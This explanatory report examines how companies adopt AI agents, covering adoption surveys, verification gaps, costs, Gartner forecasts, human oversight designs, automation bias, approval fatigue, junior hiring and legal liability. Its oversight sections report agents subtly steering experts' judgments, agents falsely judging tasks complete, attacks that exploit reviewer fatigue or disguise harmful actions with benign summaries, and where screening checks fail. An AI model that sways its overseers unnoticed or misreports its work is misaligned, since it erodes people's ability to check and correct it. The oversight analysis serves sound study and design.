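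Companies adopting agents can skip some of those steps. A company can add an agent to its existing accounting software and remove it a week later, while a factory owner had to scrap a working engine and wait years for a new building. The company can also try the agent in one office before using it in the others. Most of its employees already have a computer and an internet connection, which companies had to install before they could use earlier generations of office technology.

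Agents may also shorten the steps that remain. Much of the cost of new business software comes from connecting it to old systems, converting records and writing tests, which is programming work that agents do well. Companies already seem to use them this way. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Among large companies, 31 per cent were scaling such agents. The analogy with electricity is weak here, because electric motors could not redesign a factory.

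The third argument is that people who predicted slow progress have a poor record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Most forecasters on one panel expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

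Some forecasts of AI progress were close to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a different group, whose median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics problems was 40 per cent, compared with a result of 40.7 per cent. The group was also fairly close on two other tests, but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

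Todd's results on ordinary work are the most relevant to the pace of adoption. Forecasters underestimated only somewhat how far AI would change that work. Most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. They also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Their big errors concerned what models can do and how much money AI companies earn.

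Revenue is some evidence of adoption, because customers who pay by use are unlikely to triple their bills for software that nobody opens. But revenue also includes individuals' personal subscriptions and spending by a small number of very heavy users, many of them programmers, so it can double even if no more companies let agents make decisions such as approving refunds.

Much of the disagreement is about which of the slow steps agents can do themselves. Agents can write the code that links a payment system to a warehouse database, but they can't decide who in the company will answer for a wrong payment, and they can't yet be the only check on their own work. Evidence from inside companies suggests that projects get stuck on the last two steps.

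### Results that nobody can check cheaply enough

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their use of AI in software engineering. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. The paper places each company on a scale from 0, where individuals use AI tools on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves.

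| Highest level in regular use | Companies |
|---|---|
| 1: the company provides AI assistants | 7 |
| 2: agents handle specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3: people direct several agents that divide up the work | 1 |
| 4 or 5: agents build or maintain whole systems | 0 |

Four of the companies had built more advanced agents as experiments but had not put them into regular use. One company, in a safety-regulated industry, had several agents that broke down possible malfunctions, judged the severity of each and drew up a table of safety requirements. To use the system for real safety work, the company would have needed to document limits on the system's behavior, which it could not do because the same input may produce different outputs.

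The researchers use the term "verification gap" for this difference between what agents can do and what companies can put into use, and they divide it into two problems. The first is missing information. An agent may not know the company's internal definitions, its in-house programming languages or why someone made a decision years ago. Confidentiality makes this worse, because companies that can't send their data to an outside provider often run smaller, less capable models on their own machines.

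The other problem is that no automatic test covers everything that matters. Software can check that code runs and avoids known faults, but a person has to judge whether it does what the customer wanted or serves a regulation's purpose. All four companies at level 2 kept human verification, and one required two evaluators for every code review.

Human checking limits the gains from an agent, however fast it is. If an engineer needs 30 minutes to write a change and 10 minutes to check one that an agent wrote, the agent can at most triple the engineer's output. If two people have to check each change, the limit falls to 1.5 times. For difficult tasks the gain can disappear, and two interviewees said it was quicker to write some code from scratch than to examine the AI's version line by line.

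Companies have gained a lot from agents whose work is easy to check. At one level 2 company, code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks, and helps explain why so many of the advanced examples come from software.

The study is good evidence of why projects stall, but it does not reliably show how many do. It is small, and the researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. In some large companies they spoke to only one person, who may not have known what other departments were doing.

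### Data, ownership and old processes

HFS Research's *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, a larger survey of 505 decision-makers at companies among the world's 2,000 largest, found related obstacles outside software engineering. HFS ran the survey with Infosys, an IT services company that earns money from the kind of reorganisation the report recommends.

Forty-four per cent of respondents cited gaps in data and infrastructure, and only 16 per cent had data available in real time. If a warehouse system sends its records overnight, an agent that pays invoices will treat goods that arrived this morning as missing. Only 12 per cent of respondents were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

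Many companies had not settled who was in charge of agents. In 28 per cent, several departments had fragmented or competing responsibilities, and another 20 per cent were still debating the question. HFS reports that 83 per cent of the most advanced companies had a dedicated team drawn from several departments, compared with 10 per cent of the least advanced. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the most advanced group seems to contain only 29 respondents. HFS's description of an advanced company also includes clear accountability, so some of the difference comes from the definition.

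The survey also found that many companies, like the early factory owners, were adopting the new technology without changing much about how they worked. Thirty-seven per cent were adding agents to existing workflows and 32 per cent were making limited improvements, while only about one in five were redesigning workflows so that agents could act more independently.

Everett Rogers, the sociologist who popularised the S-curve, divided adoption into five stages: knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) says Rogers's theory places most failures in the last two stages, after an organisation has decided to adopt. Surveys that ask whether a company "has" agents mostly measure the decision stage.

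Costa, of the IT services company HCLTech, extends this idea to six hurdles that an AI project must clear, from choosing a model to earning money. If 61 per cent of projects clear each hurdle, only 5 per cent clear all six (0.61⁶). That matches a much-quoted finding from a 2025 MIT research project that about 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. But Costa chose rates that would give a small number, as many other combinations would. The calculation is more useful for showing how little it helps to fix one hurdle, since even a perfect model that got every project over the first would raise the share that succeed only from 5 to about 8 per cent.

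Better models can create work for the companies that adopt them. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on a VentureBeat survey from October of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47 per cent of their companies had replaced the model inside a working AI system. Of these, 70 per cent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36 per cent needed more than a month, and only 13 per cent found it almost effortless. A company that needs five weeks for each replacement would spend 15 weeks a year adopting three new models. It might sensibly skip two of them, and its agents would then lag behind the best available models because of the engineering work, not caution.

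### What it costs to run

About one in five respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The share ranged from 25 per cent in technology to 12 per cent in consumer goods and retail. About one in ten respondents said these costs had limited their organisation's use of agents in particular.

Prices per token have fallen, but according to Michael Chui, who co-wrote the report, token use has grown even faster. If the price halves and use triples, the bill rises by 50 per cent. Agents use more tokens than a chatbot that answers once, because they read records, plan, check their results and sometimes start again.

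Cost seems to limit heavy users of AI more than it stops other companies from starting. The companies that reported the best results from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. Even so, 60 per cent of respondents expected their organisation's investment in AI to rise over the next year.

### Profits and jobs

In the McKinsey survey, 80 per cent of people who use AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37 per cent of respondents said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, even though many more large companies were scaling agents.

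Automation may add little to profit at first partly because the processes companies automate first are small, as were the industries that first used steam. Suppose a manufacturer earns an operating profit of €100 million and spends €3 million a year on processing invoices. An agent that halves this cost saves €1.5 million, which raises profit by only 1.5 per cent. The finance director might not notice that increase among changes in prices and sales. Similarly, around 40 per cent of survey respondents whose companies used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, mostly by 10 per cent or less.

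The time agents save may also bring no financial gain. If an agent saves each of 20 clerks half an hour a day, it frees more than one full-time post's worth of hours, but the company gains financially only if it gives the clerks other useful work or employs fewer of them.

Speeding up one step does less for a whole process than it may seem. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, gives the factor by which total output rises:

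1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose writing code is 40 per cent of the work behind a software release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating. An agent that makes coding three times as fast would raise the number of releases by 36 per cent. Even one that wrote code instantly would raise it by only 67 per cent. Such a company may gain more from speeding up its reviews than from buying a faster model.

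McKinsey calls 6 per cent of respondents "high performers" because they attribute at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. It presents workflow redesign as one of the things that set their companies apart. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

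Redesigning workflows goes with much better odds of a large return, but most companies that tried it had yet to see one. Roughly 67 of the 92 high performers had redesigned their workflows, as had roughly 357 of the 1,429 other companies. High performers therefore made up about 16 per cent of the companies that had redesigned their workflows, compared with about 2 per cent of those that had not.

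It is also unclear whether redesigning workflows led to high performance or followed it. A company that is already making money from AI can afford to reorganise, and high performers also spend more on AI. The survey identifies high performers by what respondents believe about their profits, and an executive who led a redesign may overrate its results. Over the past year the share of high performers that had redesigned workflows rose from 55 per cent to nearly three-quarters, while high performers remained 6 per cent of the sample. If redesign reliably produced high performers within a year, their share should have started to grow.

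These figures are also the closest thing to a test of the J-curve so far, and they are inconclusive. Profits were flat after a year of heavier use, as the theory predicts for the early phase, but the rise it predicts afterwards has not appeared.

Twenty-eight per cent of HFS's respondents saw no measurable value from agents yet, but none expected that to still be true in one to two years. Executives' forecasts about AI's effects on their own companies deserve some scepticism. In 2025, 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 per cent reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in respondents does not explain the gap.

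Even so, the share of organisations expecting staff numbers to fall over the next year has risen to 39 per cent. If the same proportion of these predictions come true as last time, about 17 per cent of organisations will report a reduction. Staff numbers are an imperfect sign of adoption, though, because a company can use an agent to handle more work with the same people or to hire fewer new ones.

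### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner has published several forecasts about AI agents with target dates between 2026 and 2028. Journalists and vendors quote them widely, but some are hard to check because Gartner does not define what it is counting.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% of business applications include task-specific agents | August 2025 | 2026 | Possible, but no published count can confirm it |
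| Companies cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Plausible, and compatible with fast adoption |
| 40% of enterprises demote or decommission autonomous agents | May 2026 | 2027 | Too high if it covers all enterprises |
| Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | June 2025 | 2028 | Probably too high |
| At least 80% of governments use agents to automate routine decisions | March 2026 | 2028 | Depends on what "automate" means |

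In June 2025 Gartner predicted that 33 per cent of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later it predicted a higher share two years sooner, with up to 40 per cent including task-specific agents by 2026. The term "task-specific agents" may cover simpler products, and "up to 40 per cent" would be correct even if the share were only 10 per cent.

Gartner attributed the cancellations it forecast to rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. The later surveys support all three reasons to some extent. But the origin of the 40 per cent figure is unclear, because in the poll that accompanied the forecast, Gartner asked 3,412 people at a webinar how much their organisations had invested, not how many projects they had cancelled. Gartner's analyst also argued in June 2025 that models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals, but they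 have improved a great deal since then.

Companies could cancel many agent projects without giving up on agents. A company that starts ten projects, cancels five and begins six more has met Gartner's forecast and has more projects than before. The share of large companies in McKinsey's survey that did not use agents fell from 30 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026, so there is no sign of a general move away from agents.

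In the newest forecast, Gartner (2026) expects 40 per cent of enterprises to demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong. A company can demote an agent only if it has already given it some autonomy. If about 40 per cent of large companies have moved beyond trials, and between a third and a half of those let agents complete some actions without approval, then only 13 to 20 per cent of large companies have an agent they could demote. The forecast can't come true for enterprises in general unless many more of them give agents some autonomy first. It is more believable as a forecast about companies that already have autonomous agents, especially if withdrawing one permission from one agent counts as a demotion.

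Nobody measures the share of work decisions that agents make, so the 15 per cent figure can only be checked with a rough estimate. Todd put the share of work tasks done with AI assistance at 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025 and forecast 12 per cent by 2027. Another year of growth at the same rate would bring it to about 17 per cent in 2028. For agents to make 15 per cent of decisions by then, they would have to work alone on nearly all AI-assisted tasks. At least 27 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample had no visible human involvement. If agents worked alone on 27 per cent of AI-assisted tasks in 2028, they would handle about 5 per cent of all work tasks.

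This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because tasks, tool calls and decisions are not the same. It also depends on what counts as a decision. If routing an email counts, a few high-volume systems alone could reach 15 per cent, even if agents made very few of the choices that managers would call decisions.

Gartner (2026) expects at least 80 per cent of governments to use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. It also expects 70 per cent of government agencies to require a human in the loop by 2029 for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. If a person has to approve each of those decisions before it takes effect, agents will be widely used in government but won't have the authority to make those decisions themselves.

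## Can people still supervise the agents?

People can still supervise agents if they check a small, well-chosen part of the work and software limits the damage from the rest. Where companies use agents heavily, nobody has time to read everything the agents produce. Experiments suggest that people who work with an agent often accept its judgement without checking it.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor has to know what the agent did, understand it, have time to act, and have the power to stop or reverse it. A clerk who finds a wrong payment in last month's log may understand exactly what happened, but can only ask for the money back. The Cigna doctors could have stopped any refusal they signed, but they did not open the files, so they could not tell which ones were wrong.

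*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently check what the agent is doing. For example, a clerk giving an approval needs to see the warehouse record as well as the agent's summary of the delivery.

Agents make it especially hard for people to check payments in time. A company with 10,000 invoices a month has about 500 each working day. If its agent prepares all 500 payments at nine o'clock and the payment system holds them for an hour, a clerk who spends three minutes on each can check only 20 before the money leaves.

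### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Agents can work far more hours than the people who direct them. In Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own staff, Wilmers and colleagues put agents' hours at six times employees' hours. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to 1. These ratios depend on how one counts an hour. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers counted every helper agent's time separately, so ten helpers that run for an hour count as ten hours. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that shorter waits may count as work. For employees, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week.

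The study also estimated that non-technical staff, reading at 250 words a minute, would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the figures by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
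| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Nobody needs to read all of it, just as a finance director does not read every email from the accounts department. But the estimate covers only reading, and checking a figure against the original document takes longer. In finance, where one wrong digit can be expensive, the result effectively rules out line-by-line supervision.

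News coverage has also quoted a figure of 80 per cent for the time agents spend waiting for people. This is the share of elapsed time in interactive sessions, or about 48 minutes of an hour-long session. It is not a share of employees' time, and it excludes agents that run without a person in the session. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports the figure correctly in the body of the article, but the summary line wrongly describes it as a share of delays.

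Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents produce. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some of the time agents spend waiting is good for supervision, because they are not acting until a person answers their questions. The danger is that a company may shorten the waits by having agents act without asking.

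Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, which the study calls "meta-work". They write agents that sort other agents' requests, set agents to review each other's output, and monitor the results. The share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). One engineer complained that agents make every request sound equally urgent.

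Some evidence suggests that code quality has not fallen as volume has increased. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the system. This is reassuring about the faults they noticed, but it can't show whether they missed more faults in the agents' code.

### Checking 10,000 invoices a month

Suppose an agent prepares the payments for 10,000 invoices a month. If clerks review each one for three minutes, they spend 500 hours, which is the work of about three full-time employees. If software flags the 5 per cent that look most suspicious and the clerks review only those, they spend 25 hours.

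Now suppose 200 of the invoices are flawed, the software flags 80 per cent of these, and the clerks spot 90 per cent of the flawed ones they see. The clerks see 160 flawed invoices and catch 144. The other 56 of the 200 get through, 40 because the software did not flag them and 16 because the clerks missed them.

If the clerks reviewed everything and still spotted 90 per cent of the flawed invoices, only 20 would get through. The company would spend 475 extra hours to catch 36 more, or about 13 hours for each. At €40 an hour, full review would be worth the money only if the average flaw cost more than about €530.

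But the clerks probably could not keep up a 90 per cent detection rate if they reviewed every invoice. Almost one in three flagged invoices is flawed, which gives a clerk good reason to look closely, compared with one in 50 of all invoices. If their rate fell below 72 per cent, reviewing every invoice would catch fewer flaws than reviewing only the flagged ones and cost 20 times as much.

In this example, improving the software also helps more than improving the clerks. Clerks who caught every flawed invoice they checked would cut the number that get through from 56 to 40. Software that flagged 90 per cent of the flawed invoices instead of 80 would cut it to 38 with the same clerks.

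### Automation bias

The calculation uses a fixed detection rate for the reviewer, but that rate depends on how the machine presents its work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A payment screen that requires one click to approve but a written reason to reject would create the same imbalance in effort.

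Agents can influence experts' judgment too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies and treatments.

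Each specialist used Claude Code to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether it should expand or end an advice service for farms. The analysis involved four choices between defensible methods, such as two ways to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the specialists did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data and change its position if the evidence was clearly against it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

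The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. More experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

When the agent favoured one final recommendation over the other, the effect was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But the agent's positions on the four technical choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would therefore have missed the stage where the agent had most of its influence.

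Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. An auditor interviewing them would have heard sincere, competent reasons, with little sign that these came from the agent.

Both options in this trial were defensible, so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 6 per cent of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55 per cent of those done without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The result is therefore a warning about the independence of human review, not the quality of assisted work. The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after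 the first 17 participants had started.

Older research on experts is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker than that of the other six. Most of those six used online crowdworkers, who earn more by working quickly and had no stake in the answer.

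These findings fit the Anthropic trial if experts are good at spotting errors but easily led where there is no clear error. An accounts clerk who cares about the result will probably notice the mismatch between 420 filters and 400. But the same clerk may accept the agent's view on whether to pay in part or wait for the full delivery, and later remember it as their own. The researchers suggest that agents should ask for the person's view first, or present the best case for both options.

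### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue builds up with repetition, whereas automation bias can affect even the first decision of the day. People who keep approving harmless requests stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two systems. In one, the reviewer receives five requests and reads each carefully. In the other, the reviewer receives hundreds, and by the three-hundredth is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through.

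The paper concludes that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe, and that companies should treat people's attention as a limited resource. This follows if fatigue is strong enough, but the example does not show at what point more requests start to reduce safety. That point probably varies with the task, and a company would have to measure it. There also seems to be less experimental evidence for approval fatigue among people who supervise agents than there is evidence for automation bias.

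*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic have both named approval fatigue as a central weakness of confirmation prompts. It also cites work by Google DeepMind on attackers who might deliberately cause this fatigue, or give reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the wider problem of agents acting faster than their overseers can follow. This can begin long before anything visibly goes wrong, because as long as the agent makes no mistakes, a reviewer who has stopped reading leaves the same record of approvals as a careful one.

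### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

If reviewers miss many errors, requiring human review may do harm by making an unreliable system look safe. Ben Green made this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 40 policies and found that people are unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs each decision, and that official can take the blame for errors that nobody could realistically have caught.

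Under Green's proposal, which does not call for removing the official, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would review the justification and the evidence before the system went into use.

The argument has become more relevant since then. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House's framework to state legislation.

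A defender of human review can accept that people miss errors but still prefer a weak check to none. Suppose automation bias halves the invoice clerks' detection rate to 45 per cent. They would still catch 72 flawed invoices in 25 hours, which is a worthwhile use of their time. The research on experts also suggests that reviewers with a stake in the outcome do better than Green's argument implies. Human review also at least lets a supplier or patient who thinks a decision is wrong ask a person to reconsider it.

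This is a good answer to the claim that human review is useless, but it only partly answers Green's point about legitimacy. The 72 catches are a pure gain only if the company would have used the agent the same way without the clerks. If managers raise the agent's payment limit from €1,000 to €10,000 because "a person checks everything", the extra losses could easily exceed what the clerks save.

Companies can test their reviewers by planting errors, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners watch. An accounts department could slip 100 flawed test invoices into the flagged pile over a few months and block any payment on them. If the clerks caught 90, the company could estimate their detection rate to within about 6 percentage points. The test would take five hours of the clerks' time and provide much of the evidence Green demands.

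### Comparing the designs

Companies can divide the checking between people and software in several ways, and each has its own weak point.

| Design | Main strength | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Stops errors before they take effect | There are too many requests to read |
| Approval by risk | Saves attention for important cases | The risk rule misjudges a case |
| Spending and access limits | Work without anyone watching | Errors stay below the limit and add up |
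| Sampling afterwards | Finds repeated errors cheaply | Errors are rare or irreversible |
| Automated screening | Keeps up with the agent | The screen and the agent share a blind spot |
| Agents that stop to ask | Brings in a person when the agent is unsure | The agent is confident and wrong |

Having a person approve every action suits a process with a few large decisions, such as the purchase of a factory site. For longer tasks, a person can approve the agent's plan once instead of approving each of 50 steps. This takes much less of the person's attention, but it gives them little control if the agent later departs from the plan.

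When a rule sends actions for approval according to their risk, the quality of the rule matters more than the diligence of the reviewer, as the invoice calculation showed. The form of approval also matters, because a clerk who has to enter the amount is more likely to check the delivery than one who only presses a button. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a "return of control" for harder ones, which lets the person change the details or add information before the action goes ahead.

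Spending and access limits don't rely on anyone's attention, so fatigue can't weaken them. But they allow any payment within the limits, whether or not it is correct. An agent with a limit of €1,000 per invoice could pay out €10 million across 10,000 invoices, so a company also needs a limit on the total.

A company can use sampling to estimate how much the other checks miss. In the example, 9,500 invoices go unflagged and 40 of them are flawed. An auditor who checks 200 of these 9,500 at random, which takes 10 hours, has a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw. After several months of such samples, the company would have a usable estimate of the filter's failure rate.

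In automated screening, a second program or AI model examines each action and blocks it or passes it to a person. This is the only way to check everything when the agents' weekly output would take 424 hours to read. But like any AI reviewer, the screen will miss errors that come from a record it shares with the agent. Too many false alarms also bring back approval fatigue.

When an agent stops to ask for human input, people can focus on the cases where it is uncertain. But an agent that wrongly assesses a task as complete, as many did in Zapier's tests, is unlikely to ask. This design works best alongside checks that do not depend on the agent's own assessment of its work.

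Combining the designs makes sense because they fail under different conditions. The invoice company could cap payments, have clerks review the flagged 5 per cent, and audit 200 of the rest. This would take about 35 hours a month, compared with 500 for reviewing everything, and the audit would give the company a fair idea of the errors it was missing.

### How many companies have such controls

Few companies say that their controls are well developed. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 21 per cent said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74 per cent planned to deploy agents within two years. The consulting firm surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025.

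Deloitte concludes that agents are spreading faster than the guardrails. That is probably right, but the 21 per cent figure does not show how many of the other companies were using agents, and a company without agents hardly needs a mature way to govern them. The figure could also be too high, because the respondents were directly involved in their companies' AI projects and were judging their own arrangements. It is also more than a year old.

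Having a governance model is also weak evidence that reviewers catch errors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish measures of how well they can oversee their agents and intervene in what they do, and that outside evaluators verify safety practices. Ordinary companies could report similar measures, such as the share of planted errors that their reviewers caught.

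### Where future supervisors will come from

Most people who can judge an agent's work learned how by doing that work themselves. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on a 2025 study of the company's engineers, reports that they need technical skill to supervise Claude but may lose that skill by relying on it. Engineers said they took on a wider range of tasks but got less practice in their specialities. They also asked Claude routine questions before going to colleagues, which left fewer chances for mentoring.

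This loss of skill is not inevitable. Anthropic ran an experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers built two features with a code library they had never used, then took a quiz. Among those who used AI, the ones who showed better mastery had asked it for explanations or asked follow-up questions, as well as using it to write code. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show how skills change over years, but it suggests that a company can influence what its staff learn through its instructions on how to use AI.

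Using the tool well can help junior workers only if they are hired, and the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent between early 2025 and mid-2026. The junior share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent over the same period. About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these figures are shares and that technical hiring grew over the period. The number of junior hires would still have fallen unless technical hiring at least tripled. In non-technical departments, such as accounts, juniors remained about a quarter of new hires. The study acknowledges that none of Anthropic's measures to protect employees, such as moving them to new roles, directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

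Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies showed a similar pattern of few layoffs but reduced hiring. Dominguez cites Stanford research that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and it came from fewer hires rather than more layoffs. Executives told Deloitte they were giving priority to automating data entry, reconciliation and first-level customer support, but they worried about this because many careers begin in those jobs.

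If companies cut junior hiring, any resulting shortage of supervisors would appear only years later. Suppose a finance department needs one new supervisor every two years, and one junior hire in five becomes a supervisor after eight years. The department then has to hire five juniors every two years. If it cuts junior hiring by two-thirds, it will still get a new supervisor every two years for the next eight years, but after that only one every six years.

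The department might need fewer supervisors by then, or could hire them from other companies. But that works only while those companies still train people, and each company saves money by leaving the training to the others. Hochstein similarly argues that a software industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers.

A company could keep some of the ordinary work for people to practise on. If clerks processed 2 per cent of the 10,000 invoices a month without seeing the agent's answers, they would handle 200, which is about seven days' work for one clerk at 30 invoices a day. The agent could process the same invoices separately, and each disagreement would show either a mistake by the agent or something the clerk still has to learn.

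## Who is answerable for an agent's decision?

A company generally has to answer for what its AI agents do, just as it answers for its employees and its website. Nobody can sue the agent, because the law does not treat software as a person. The law is less settled on when a human must take part in a decision, and on how much of a loss the company can recover from the agent's vendor.

### The chatbot that offered a refund

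After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

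In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust it less than any other page.

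Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, so under the ruling a company is liable for a chatbot's wrong answer only if it failed to take reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not supply the contract terms it relied on. A company with thorough test records might do better, although the tribunal did not say how much testing would be enough.

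Barry Sookman (2024) describes the case as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Other courts don't have to follow it, but its main point is hard to dispute, since a company that could disown its software would have an incentive to let software make all its risky promises.

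### Contracts that nobody has read

An agent can also bind a company to a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. If the manufacturer's agent accepts a supplier's email raising the price of filters from €30 to €33, the manufacturer would normally be bound to the new price under a rule like this. An internal instruction never to accept price rises would probably not release it from the contract if the supplier did not know about the instruction.

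The law is less clear when software does something absurd. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading software to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the company that had gained from them, sued. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal sided with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the software, because the program could only follow its instructions. That test doesn't suit an AI agent well, because its developers can't list in advance the deals it might make.

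The United Nations' trade-law commission offered countries an optional rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. The other party to a contract can't rely on an action by a company's agent if that party knew, or should have known, that the company could not reasonably have expected it. Under that rule, a supplier that has sold the manufacturer about 420 filters a month for years would have to query an order for 42,000.

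### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

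Article 22 protects only individuals. Someone refused a job or a loan can use it to challenge the decision, but a supplier that trades as a company can't use it to challenge an unpaid invoice.

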